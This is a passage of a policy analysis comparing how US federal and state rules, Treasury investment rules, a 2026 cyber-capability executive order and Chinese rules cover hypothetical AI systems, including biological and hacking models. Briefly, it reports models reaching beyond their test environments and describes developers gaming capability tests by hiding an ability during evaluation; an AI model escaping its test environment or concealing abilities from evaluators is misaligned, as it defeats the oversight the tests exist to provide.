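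But the federal bill requires both high revenue and high spending. King objects that a research company could spend far more than $10 billion before selling anything and still not count as "very large". Such a company would be in the lowest tier, because even a "large" developer needs more than $50 million in revenue. It could train the most powerful model in the world without having to write a safety framework. King proposes putting a company in the top tier if it passes either the revenue or the spending threshold. Congress should make the same change to the middle tier.

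California considered a more flexible approach. An early version of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if less wealthy developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The report would have included a proposal for dealing with these developers, but the legislature would have had to pass a new law to classify them as "large developers". Lawmakers later dropped the provision.

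The objection that a small developer can build a dangerous model covers two problems. If the model is general-purpose and uses more than 10^26 operations, its developer already has some duties, and lower revenue thresholds would give it more. This problem will grow as computing becomes cheaper and smaller companies can afford such models. If the model is narrow or uses little compute, changing the revenue thresholds makes no difference, because a developer's size matters only if its model meets the laws' other criteria. A nonprofit that released B would have no duties under these laws, even with Google's revenue.

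### The five systems under state law and the federal bill

Only A, the very large general-purpose model, is a frontier model under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. Its developer has all the state duties if the company's revenue exceeds $500 million a year. A company valued at many billions of dollars may still earn less than that. Under the federal bill, A's developer could be in any of the three tiers, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model in an emergency.

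D is general-purpose, but its training used far fewer than 10^26 operations, so no developer duties would apply to it. Under these texts, officials in California, New York, Illinois and Washington could not designate it individually, as the European Commission can. The Secretary could restrict D only if it derived from a model already under an emergency order. D's hacking ability matters more under the executive order of June 2026, which sorts models by measured cyber skill.

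B and C have no duties under any of the four texts. New York exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research on AI, so C could be exempt there even if it met the definition of a frontier model. E, the abuse-image model, is far too small and specialised to count as a frontier model, but the FRONTIER Act would let states keep and extend their laws protecting children from sexually explicit AI content.

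## Lower compute thresholds for models trained on biological data

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act each set a single compute threshold of 10^26 operations, far above what System B, the nonprofit's biological sequence model, used in training. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, also had a separate threshold for such models that was a thousand times lower. The order lasted less than 15 months, and the Commerce Department never finished the rules for applying it. A similar threshold remains in a Treasury rule on investment in Chinese technology, but in October 2026 the Treasury proposed removing it.

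### Executive Order 14110

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing powerful models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industries that matter to national defence. The Secretary was supposed to set technical criteria for the models covered and update them regularly. Until then, companies had to report on any model trained with more than:

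- 10^26 operations, whatever the data
- 10^23 operations, if the training used "primarily biological sequence data".

The order did not explain either number. At the rate Heim and Koessler used, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000. About 530 A100 processors running at full speed could do that many in a week. The order also required owners of computing clusters to report any with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster that size could in theory reach the biological threshold in 17 minutes, so a laboratory could train a reportable biological model on a cluster far too small to report.

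Companies had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done about them.

The Commerce Department's standards agency would write guidance for these tests. Until then, companies had to report any results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of tools to influence events. The order did not clearly require companies to run tests they would otherwise have skipped, and this part of it did not let the Secretary block a model's release.

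One of these items made little sense for most biological models, because their weights are open and developers have no need to keep them secure after release. The test results would still have been useful, particularly if developers had submitted them before publishing the weights.

The Commerce Department started with general-purpose models. Soon after the order came out, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had concluded that biological models would get more oversight than general-purpose ones, which was a fair reading of the two thresholds.

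### A definition that did not fit

The order said that the reports were about "dual-use foundation models". To meet its definition, a model had to:

- learn from broad data, generally by self-supervision (for example, by predicting hidden or missing parts of the data)
- have at least tens of billions of parameters
- be applicable across a wide range of contexts
- perform very well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did.

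This definition fits a large chatbot better than it fits most biological sequence models. Most of these models learn by self-supervision, but their data are DNA, RNA or protein sequences, which are broad only by the standards of biology. Few have tens of billions of parameters. The order's first example of a dangerous task was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use weapons, whereas a protein-design tool is mainly useful to someone who already knows some biology.

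The biological threshold could therefore be read in two ways. It could apply only to dual-use foundation models, in which case it covered almost nothing, because a model trained primarily on biological sequences would rarely meet that definition. Or it could stand on its own and cover every biological model above 10^23 operations. The second reading is better, because the order applied the thresholds to "any model" and there would have been no reason to write a special number for a nearly empty class. But a developer that didn't want to report had a reasonable argument for the first reading.

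Nonprofits and universities could also argue that they did not have to report on models, because that duty fell on "companies", while the duty to report on clusters also fell on individuals and "other organizations or entities". The two clauses were drafted at the same time, so the difference was presumably deliberate.

### How the Commerce Department postponed the biological threshold

On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. In September it proposed a permanent system (Federal Register, 2024). Anyone in the US conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, or planning one within six months, would have to notify the department every quarter. The department would then send questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer.

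The proposal fixed one of the order's problems by defining a company as any organised group of people, including academic institutions and research centres, so a nonprofit could not have claimed to be exempt because it wasn't a company. It also made the trigger "any AI model training run" above the threshold, whether or not the model was a dual-use foundation model.

But the proposed rule's only trigger was 10^26 operations. The department mentioned biological models in a single sentence, saying that it would deal with those above 10^23 in "a separate survey". The wider definition of a company would therefore matter for these models only if the department also used it in the survey.

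The department expected the rule to affect between zero and 15 companies, all of them rich technology firms. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. That is very little for a large AI company, but it could take up two months of one person's time in a university group. This may be one reason to survey such groups separately, though the department didn't give a reason.

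President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised its rule. This ended the duty to report for both kinds of model, as well as the Secretary's duty to keep the thresholds up to date. The loss of updates mattered more for biology, where the government had barely started.

The US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the Commerce Department, had also been looking at biological models, but without a compute threshold. In October 2024 it asked the public how developers of chemical and biological AI models test them and reduce the risk of misuse. The request covered protein-design tools, so it was relevant to System C, the university's small tool, as well as to System B. The institute was collecting ideas for good practice, not drafting requirements. Comments closed in early December, seven weeks before the revocation. In June 2025 the department renamed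 the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the request has not led to binding rules for biological models.

### A Senate bill that named biology but kept 10^26

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, introduced that December, would have gone much further than the order. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to set standards for red-teaming and cybersecurity. A developer would have had to evaluate a covered model for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks before deploying it. The office could have taken up to 90 days to review the results, and could have prohibited deployment if the developer hadn't reduced the risks enough. The bill counted an open-source release as deployment.

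A covered model had to meet all three of these conditions:

- Its training used more than 10^26 operations.
- It was either general-purpose, or its developer had designed it for work in biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber operations.
- People in the US could use it.

The second condition suits narrow AI unusually well because nobody has to decide how many tasks a model can do. A model that designs proteins meets it, and so does one that only looks for flaws in software. Any model with open weights easily meets the third condition. But a typical biological model, including B, fails the first.

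Nor was a biological model likely to reach 10^26 soon. The largest in Epoch AI's survey, xTrimoPGLM-100B, learned from a trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model that learned from the same number of tokens would reach the threshold only if it had

10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13, or about 17 trillion parameters

That is about 170 times as many as xTrimoPGLM-100B has. The drafters listed the dangerous fields but set a compute condition that almost no specialised model in those fields could meet. They could have avoided this by adding the executive order's lower threshold for models in the second half of the list.

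The bill's evaluation method had a related weakness. Evaluators would have compared a model's danger with a baseline of what a person could do "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model". The bill did not cover small biological tools, so the baseline included what a person could do with them. As those tools improved, the baseline would have risen and a large model would have seemed to add less danger, but the office would have had no power over the tools.

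Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would have sent Congress any recommended changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do. Those changes might eventually have extended the definition to smaller biological models, but only if Congress had agreed. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### The Treasury's rule on investment in China

The U.S. Department of the Treasury included a lower threshold for biology in a final rule, the *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024), but for a different purpose. The rule restricts American investment in companies that develop certain technologies and are in or connected to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. It took effect on 2 January 2025 and survived the revocation of Order 14110 because it rests on a different executive order, from August 2023.

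The rule treats an investment differently depending on the AI system that the Chinese company develops:

| Training compute | Most AI systems | Systems trained primarily on biological sequence data |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23 operations | Investor must notify the Treasury | Investor must notify the Treasury |
| Above 10^24 | Investor must notify the Treasury | Investment prohibited |
| Above 10^25 | Investment prohibited | Investment prohibited |

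The Treasury's rule sets the biological threshold ten times lower than the general one, whereas Order 14110 set it a thousand times lower. The rule also covers any "AI system", a term broad enough to include single-purpose programs, so it avoids the order's problem of deciding whether a DNA model is a foundation model.

Investors must make a reasonable effort to find out how much compute the company used and what data it trained on. They normally file a notification within 30 days of completing the deal. The rule does not require the company to test anything and does not affect what it may publish.

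The rule also prohibits investment in a company that develops an AI system intended for military use, including the design of chemical or biological weapons, regardless of how much compute is used to train the system. This prohibition would cover a Chinese version of C if its makers wanted to design weapons with it, but not if they wanted to design new enzymes.

The rule can also apply to companies that did little of the training themselves, because it counts substantially modifying someone else's model as "developing" a system. It would probably bar American investors from funding a Chinese start-up that substantially modified an open biological model trained with more than 10^24 operations and sold the result, even if the modifications cost only a few thousand dollars. The rule exempts most companies that fine-tune a model only for internal, non-commercial use.

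Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The U.S. Department of the Treasury had already begun receiving notifications, and its proposal for carrying out the act, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), reports about 100 in the first 21 months. That total covers semiconductors as well as AI, and the Treasury did not say how many involved biological models.

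The proposal, issued on 22 October 2026, would drop the compute thresholds. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that the proposal would prohibit investment in covered companies that develop any "super intelligence system". This term is the administration's new name for AI in general, not just for very advanced models. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* reports that the Treasury gave up on thresholds because the technology was advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models.

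The Treasury would also add biotechnology as a prohibited sector. WilmerHale's summary includes using biological systems to produce or modify dangerous agents and toxins, but also medicines, vaccines and biofuels. Rhodium Group also lists bioinformatics tools and sequencing technology, and notes that the Treasury mostly set no technical parameters. A Chinese company with a protein-design program could therefore be covered both as an AI developer and as a biotechnology company.

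The Treasury's proposed rule would be the first in this section to cover a tool as small as C regardless of its purpose, because it wouldn't try to tell dangerous models from harmless ones. That is tolerable in a rule meant to keep American money and expertise from a rival, since investors can put their money elsewhere. A safety law that treated every biology program as dangerous would be much harder to defend. According to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*, the Treasury's reasons include the spread of biological weapons, but also supply chains, brain-computer interfaces and China's ability to develop military technology on its own.

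Comments on the proposal are due by 7 December 2026, and the COINS Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. The existing rule, with its 10^24 threshold for biological models, stays in force until then.

### How many models pass 10^23

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* collected data on nearly a hundred biological models, including their training compute, up to 2023. It named only one primarily biological model above the threshold of 10^23 operations, the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, which took about 6 × 10^23. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

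When the order was new, the clearest example of a model above its biological threshold was xTrimoPGLM-100B, built by researchers at Tsinghua University and BioMap, a Chinese biotechnology company. The Commerce Department's proposal did not cover them because it applied only to people and organisations in the US or under US law, and the department would have had trouble getting reports from Beijing under any wording. Under the Treasury rule, an American investor in BioMap would have to notify the government of the investment because of this model, but the model's training compute, 6 × 10^23 operations, is too low for the rule to prohibit the investment.

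American developers crossed the threshold soon afterwards. EvolutionaryScale, a company founded by former Meta researchers, announced ESM3 in June 2024. Its largest version has 98 billion parameters and took about 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, ten times the order's threshold. The order was still in force, and its text appears to have required the company to report. EvolutionaryScale published the weights of only a much smaller version.

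In February 2025, the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters that was trained with about 2 × 10^24 operations. The weights, code and training data are all public. The release came a month after the revocation, but the order had also covered models in training, so the duty might have applied while the developers were building Evo 2. A Chinese model trained with the same number of operations would be well above the Treasury's 10^24 threshold. ESM3 would exceed it by only 7 percent, and a developer who knew about the rule could easily have stayed under the threshold by stopping training slightly earlier.

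Heim and Koessler worried that a threshold low enough to catch biological tools would apply to a great many developers. Epoch AI's data suggest that a threshold of 10^23 did not yet do so, though one of 10^22 would have come closer. The number of developers covered was likely to rise, because the compute used for biological models had been growing 8 to 10 times a year. At that rate, if a typical new model used a tenth of the threshold amount, its successor would exceed the threshold about a year later.

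Training compute for the largest biological models has grown more slowly than Epoch AI's average rate. It increased less than fourfold from xTrimoPGLM-100B, which finished training in June 2023, to Evo 2, whereas the average rate would have meant at least a thirtyfold increase. Two models are limited evidence of a trend, but they suggest that a threshold of 10^23 operations would have become outdated more slowly than one might have feared.

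### What "primarily" leaves out

Neither the executive order nor the Treasury rule defines "primarily" or "biological sequence data". "Primarily" ordinarily means more than half, but a regulator could measure that share in tokens, operations or separate records. The results can differ when a developer trains on some of the data several times.

Epoch AI pointed out that the lower threshold might not cover large models trained on a mix of biological and other data. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, was trained with more than 10^23 operations, and its training data included large collections of protein and gene sequences. Since these were a minority of the data, Epoch AI concluded that the order's biological threshold probably didn't apply. A general-purpose model trained with 10^25 operations could learn from all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences and still be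 trained mostly on ordinary text.

A developer could also dilute the data on purpose. Suppose that B's makers had used the same 9 trillion tokens, but replaced just over half of the DNA with English text, leaving 4.4 trillion biological tokens. The operations spent on biology would be

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (4.4 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^24

This is eleven times the order's threshold for biological models, but the model is no longer trained "primarily" on biological data, so its developer would not have had to report it until its total compute reached 10^26 operations. The text data might even make the model more useful to an inexperienced user, who could then ask it questions in English.

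Counting the operations spent on biological data, whatever their share of the total, would close this gap. But it might also cover many chatbots merely because their training data included a lot of gene databases. A general-purpose model trained with 10^25 operations, which would not otherwise have to report, would pass 10^23 if 1 percent of its data were biological. Covering such models seems acceptable if developers only have to fill in a form, but not if they have to delay a release.

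The words "sequence data" also cause problems. EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 on protein sequences, structures and descriptions of function. The threshold probably still covers ESM3, because far more sequences than structures are available. It might not cover a design tool trained mainly on structures, even if the tool did the same job. It would not cover a model trained on chemical formulas to design more toxic compounds, since small molecules don't have biological sequences.

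### Harmless models above the threshold and dangerous ones below it

The threshold applied regardless of which organisms the sequences came from. In UniProtKB, a major protein database that Epoch AI examined, about 97 percent of the entries come from organisms made of cells, such as plants, animals and bacteria, and 2 percent from viruses. A large model for breeding wheat could pass 10^23 without learning anything about human diseases, and its makers would have had to report it, while a much smaller model trained only on viruses that infect people would have been exempt. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data, but this did not affect whether the model passed the threshold.

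The error in the other direction is worse. Suppose C has 100 million parameters and learned from 100 billion tokens. Its training took

6 × (100 × 10^6) × (100 × 10^9) = 6 × 10^19 operations

C would need about 1,700 times as much compute to reach 10^23. Lowering the threshold to 10^19 would cover it, along with an enormous number of student projects. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to identify the largest biological models, which may be the ones with new capabilities, but it would miss a small tool that is dangerous because of its training data or the task it was built for. Developers can also adapt existing tools to new tasks. They adapted AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, to predict the effects of mutations. Such adaptations may add very little compute.

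A crude threshold can work if the duty it triggers is light. If reaching 10^23 operations had required one report to the government, followed by a closer look at the few models that seemed worrying, the wheat breeders would have lost some time and officials would have learned who was building the largest biological models. The order came close to this design, but it gave no one the job of taking the closer look or the power to act on the result.

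### Systems B and C

The table assumes that C was made for ordinary research. For the two Treasury rows, it also assumes that the developers are Chinese, since the rules do not otherwise apply.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | B: open biological sequence model | C: university protein-design tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | Probably reportable, at about 22 times the threshold | Not covered |
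| Commerce proposal, 2024 | Never finalised | Left to a separate survey | Not covered |
| Senate bill, 2024 | Expired | Not covered | Not covered |
| Treasury rule, 2024 | In force | Investment prohibited | Not covered |
| Treasury proposal, 2026 | Open for comment | Investment prohibited | Investment prohibited |

The Treasury's prohibitions would matter less to B and C than it appears from the table. The rule mainly covers buying shares, lending on terms that resemble ownership and setting up joint ventures, and a nonprofit or a university laboratory has no shares to sell. The rule would matter if the scientists founded a company. B's actual developer is not Chinese, and now that the executive order has been revoked, none of these rules would require it to tell the US government if it trained a model ten times larger and published the weights.

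## The US order that sorts models by measured cyber ability

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, classifies AI models by how well they can hack, as measured by secret government tests, rather than by training compute or training data. A model that passes a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government invites its developer to share it before release. The order could therefore cover a mid-sized model that the state laws and the FRONTIER Act would miss. But developers can decline, and a model's biological ability doesn't affect whether it is covered.

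### The draft that Trump rejected

According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a memo from the Washington advisory firm BGR, Trump rejected an earlier version hours before he planned to sign it on 21 May, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI czar, had raised concerns. Earlier drafts had asked developers for 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), but the final version asks for no more than 30. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) presented the cut as a concession to industry. BGR expected some people to dispute the length of the review but thought a voluntary system was "a workable starting point".

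Trump wrote in the order's opening section that advanced AI strengthens the country but also raises "new national security considerations", and nearly all his instructions concern cybersecurity. The order doesn't mention any particular incident, but a law-firm article on Mondaq, a legal news site, links it to new models that are better at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Such models help both defenders and attackers, and the order is meant to give defenders a head start.

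Other parts of the order serve the same purpose. Federal agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their own systems. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The Attorney General must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, whatever model they use.

### From the tests to the release

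The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process that would run roughly as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model.
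3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to improve the security of critical infrastructure.
6. The developer releases the model to everyone else when it likes.

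The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the trusted partners get the model. The order doesn't say how long the partners must have it before the public does. A company could give a model to a few banks and power companies on Monday and to everyone on Tuesday, which would leave the partners almost no time to fix the flaws they found. Requiring a minimum head start would help defenders more than a longer government review would.

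The order is slightly unclear about what the NSA's director decides. It gives the director "such a determination", but the sentence before is about determining a threshold, not judging individual models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reads the order as also giving the director the decision on each model. The process probably works this way in practice, since someone has to apply the threshold and the NSA knows what it is.

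The NSA also has its own use for a model that hacks well, because it spies on foreign computer networks as well as protecting American ones. The order allows for limits on how the government uses a model during the 30 days but doesn't specify them. Three days after signing it, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security. It directs security agencies to work with companies to "make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so the government is a potential customer for the models that developers give it to test.

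Under its last clause, this part of the order can't be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Developers can release a covered frontier model without telling anyone. The clause applies only to this part of the order, and it doesn't stop Congress from passing a licensing law. Elsewhere, the order preserves agencies' existing powers.

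The agencies had until 1 August to finish the tests and design the framework for developers. The order doesn't require them to publish the tests or the framework. It provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested clearinghouse funding for the coming fiscal year.

### Whether a narrow hacking model could qualify

On its face, the order covers narrow models. It sets tests for "AI models" and a threshold at which "an AI model" should receive the label. It doesn't require a minimum amount of compute, a minimum number of parameters or an ability to do many different tasks. A program that was extremely good at breaking into computers but could do nothing else would fit this wording. The clause on licensing refers to "new AI models, including frontier models", which suggests that the drafters saw frontier models as a subset of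 AI models.

The main reason for doubt is the word "frontier", which appears in both the label and the heading of this part of the order. In most other texts on AI safety, it refers to general-purpose models. But the label has a special meaning "for the purposes of this order", which may differ from the usual one. Latham & Watkins and the Congressional Research Service both point out that the order doesn't define the label. The tests and the threshold will define it, and the NSA could add a condition about size or generality without the public finding out.

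The design of the tests could also exclude some narrow tools. Suppose the NSA puts a model on a simulated company network and tells it in English to steal a file. A general-purpose model can read the instruction, choose tools and try one approach after another. A narrow program that reads software code and marks the lines likely to contain flaws cannot start the test, although a skilled attacker might find it very useful. The NSA would have to test such programs separately or measure how much they help a human expert.

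The framework also seems designed for large companies. It assumes that a developer releases a model in stages, first to the government, then to selected partners and then to everyone else. It provides for confidentiality agreements and protection against untrustworthy insiders. This suits OpenAI or Anthropic, but a university group that plans to put a hacking model's weights online may not release it in stages. The Congressional Research Service describes the framework as a request to companies developing advanced models.

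The order's text is still broad enough for the NSA to label a narrow model, and the agency would have good reason to if the model were dangerous. It is less likely that the NSA is looking for such models or that their makers would think to ask.

### Biology and the Commerce Department's agreements

A model's biological ability cannot make it a covered frontier model. A chatbot that could guide a novice through making a virus but was bad at hacking would fall below the threshold. So would System B, the nonprofit's biological sequence model, and System C, the university's protein-design tool, because neither can hack at all. Jenny Marron, who runs the think tank IAPS, welcomed the order as a stronger partnership between government and industry, but expected capabilities "in cyber and beyond" to keep challenging policy.

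Before extending the order to biology, the government would have to find a safe way to measure the ability of protein-design tools. Testers can run a hacking test on a sealed network and see whether the model got in. But to find out whether a toxin designed with a tool like C works, someone may have to make it, which is itself dangerous.

The Commerce Department has had separate arrangements that don't depend on a hacking score. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give its standards agency, NIST, access to their major new models before and after release. That trigger doesn't limit the agency to cyber tests, so it could also examine a chatbot's knowledge of biology. The Congressional Research Service observed that the agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the testing and didn't include every frontier developer. They couldn't have covered B or C, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI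 made them. The June order puts the Treasury and the security agencies in charge and gives NIST only a consulting role.

### What the September order and accord added

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump had polled his social media followers on the name, and that the order mentions no other consultation.

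The new term, “super intelligence”, covers everything that federal law already defined as AI, namely machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. It therefore includes C, which predicts how proteins behave, and programs that recommend films. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording. The June order still applies to the same models.

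The September order could matter more later. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new legal definition to Congress, which ended on 28 November. If Congress adopted a definition limited to highly capable general systems, any federal law that relied on it might stop covering narrow tools. Wiley also warned that federal terms could come to differ from those in state laws and international standards.

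The accord that six technology companies signed with Trump the same day is a separate document, as Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported. It has more to say about safety. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

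- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the other three.

The first layer includes biological and chemical risks as well as cyber risks, so the accord covers more kinds of risk than the June order. The companies that signed also promised to make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Three of them had recently disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments.

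The accord creates no legal duties, although its signatories accepted that the measures might eventually be worth turning into law. It doesn't change which models the NSA tests or what happens to them afterwards. It also covers only frontier models, so a company that followed it fully could still release a dangerous protein-design tool without an audit.

### Measuring ability or counting compute

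Heim and Koessler rated capability tests as a better guide to risk than compute, and the June order illustrates why. A hacking test could flag a mid-sized model like System D, whose extra training in finding software flaws adds little to its compute total. A model trained with 10^26 operations could also be poor at hacking, and a cybersecurity agency would then have little reason to worry about it.

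A test score is less exact than it looks, however. Suppose the NSA set 50 independent tasks of equal difficulty and required a model to complete at least 30. A model that would complete 55 percent of such tasks in the long run ought to fall short, but its chance of passing by luck would be

P(30 or more) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(50−k), for k from 30 to 50, or about 29 percent

With 200 tasks and the same 60 percent requirement, the chance falls to about 9 percent. Compute totals are also uncertain, but a developer doesn't exceed 10^26 operations by luck. A careful agency would use many tasks and repeat the tests, which takes time. If the government waits for the access period, it has at most 30 days with the model.

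The number of attempts also matters. If a model succeeds at a break-in on 3 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in 100 attempts with a probability of

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95 percent

A test with one attempt per task would make this model look harmless, but an attacker can keep trying. The score also depends on what tools the testers give the model and how long they let it work. If a developer or user later connects the model to better tools, it may cross the threshold without further training, so one test before release isn't enough. The order requires the agencies to develop and "maintain" the tests, but not to retest old models.

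Developers can game capability tests more easily than compute totals, for instance by hiding an ability during the tests and restoring it afterwards. Keeping the test tasks secret helps, because developers can't prepare a model for specific tasks they haven't seen. The order also gives developers less reason to cheat than a stricter law would, since the label brings no duties. Some may even want the label, because the order tells officials to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered frontier models where appropriate, and these are potential customers.

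A bigger problem is that the government must test a model before it can classify it. A compute threshold avoids this because developers can estimate compute in advance. Under the June order, officials may need access to a model to find out whether it is covered, but the framework offers formal access only to covered models. The order partly solves this by letting developers ask about unfinished models. The NSA can also test any model that is on sale or available to download, but by then attackers can use it too. If a developer keeps its model private and doesn't ask, the NSA may learn nothing until release.

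The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. To cover developers who stay out, the government could require them to report large training runs and then test the resulting models, much as Heim and Koessler proposed. But filtering by compute would exclude the smaller models that capability tests are best at catching. For those, it would make more sense to require a report from anyone who deliberately trains a model of any size to attack software.

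Classifying the process also has drawbacks. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that it may limit transparency, and that the government could widen or narrow its review without telling or consulting the public. Congress and outside researchers would find it hard to judge whether the threshold was sensible. A small company is likely to be worse off than a large one, because it may have no contacts at the NSA and no staff with the security clearances to discuss its results.

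The government has good reason to hide the tasks, since publishing them would help developers prepare for the tests and might help attackers. It has less reason to hide the threshold, which officials could describe without revealing the tasks, for example as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. Most AI companies with safety frameworks already publish their own capability thresholds.

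### A label that developers cannot refuse

Developers can choose whether to give the government early access, but the order doesn't require their consent before the NSA tests or labels a model. *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, from the German technology site heise online, mockingly calls the developers "voluntold". The NSA shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn that its model has the label. The order provides no way to appeal and states that nobody can use it to enforce a right against the government in court.

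The label has no legal consequences under the order, but customers, insurers, investors and other parts of the government may care whether the NSA considers a model dangerous. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and contrasted this with the order's voluntary approach. A developer that knows officials can require a suspension may not feel free to refuse a request for 30 days of access.

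This objection is a good reason to tell developers their results and let them challenge mistakes. It only weakly supports requiring their consent to a label, because a developer with a dangerous model could then avoid the label by refusing. The European Commission can also designate a model without the provider's consent, though the provider can ask it to reconsider.

Joining the framework has drawbacks even for a willing developer. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a developer may face detailed questions about its model's design, training data and safety tests. Government systems that hold the answers could attract hackers. A developer might also break its promise by accident if it underestimated a new model and released it without asking. Heise saw the right to ask in advance as protection against this.

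### Systems A and D under the order

System A, the very large general-purpose model, would probably qualify as a covered frontier model, because the most advanced general-purpose models tend to be good at writing and analysing software. The decision would not depend on its compute total or its developer's revenue. If A were bad at hacking, it wouldn't qualify, although California would still regulate it as a frontier model.

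System D, the mid-sized model trained to find software flaws, is the better test of the order. No state law covers it, but it could score higher than A on the NSA's tests, and the order does not exclude models for being small. Its developer could ask the NSA for an assessment, share the model for up to 30 days and then give it to selected hospitals and utilities, which could use it to find their weaknesses before attackers did.

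The developer could instead ignore the NSA and publish D's weights the same afternoon. Doing so would not violate the order, even if the NSA had already labelled the model. Trusted partners would then get no head start. Prosecutors could charge anyone who used D to break into a computer, but only after identifying them.

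## China, Japan and India: rules by service and use

China's binding AI rules depend on what a company offers to the public, not on a model's training compute or its score in a hacking test. A start-up that opens a small chatbot to the public has to register it with the government, but a company that trains a very large model and uses it only internally does not. Japan and India don't sort models into tiers either, and both chose to rely mostly on existing laws.

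### What companies in China must file, test and label

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on three overlapping sets of rules. The oldest took effect in March 2022 and covers algorithms that recommend or rank content, such as those that choose the next video in an app. Providers must file details with the CAC within ten working days of launch if their service has what the CAC calls "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means that it can influence what people think or get them to act together. The filing includes the type of algorithm, its field of use and the company's own safety assessment.

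China's deep synthesis rules, which took effect in January 2023, apply to services that generate or alter text, images, voices, video or virtual scenes. Providers must verify users' identities, check what users type in and what the software produces, and label anything that could mislead the public, such as a swapped face.

The CAC and other ministries wrote the third set of rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (English text from AGORA), after ChatGPT appeared. The measures took effect in August 2023 and cover services that generate content for the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawful training data, label what their models produce and act against illegal content. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must also apply to the CAC for a security assessment and file its algorithm. Officials first proposed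 an assessment for every public service, according to the Library of Congress (2023), but narrowed the requirement in the final version. The change has made little difference to chatbots, because regulators treat them as able to influence public opinion.

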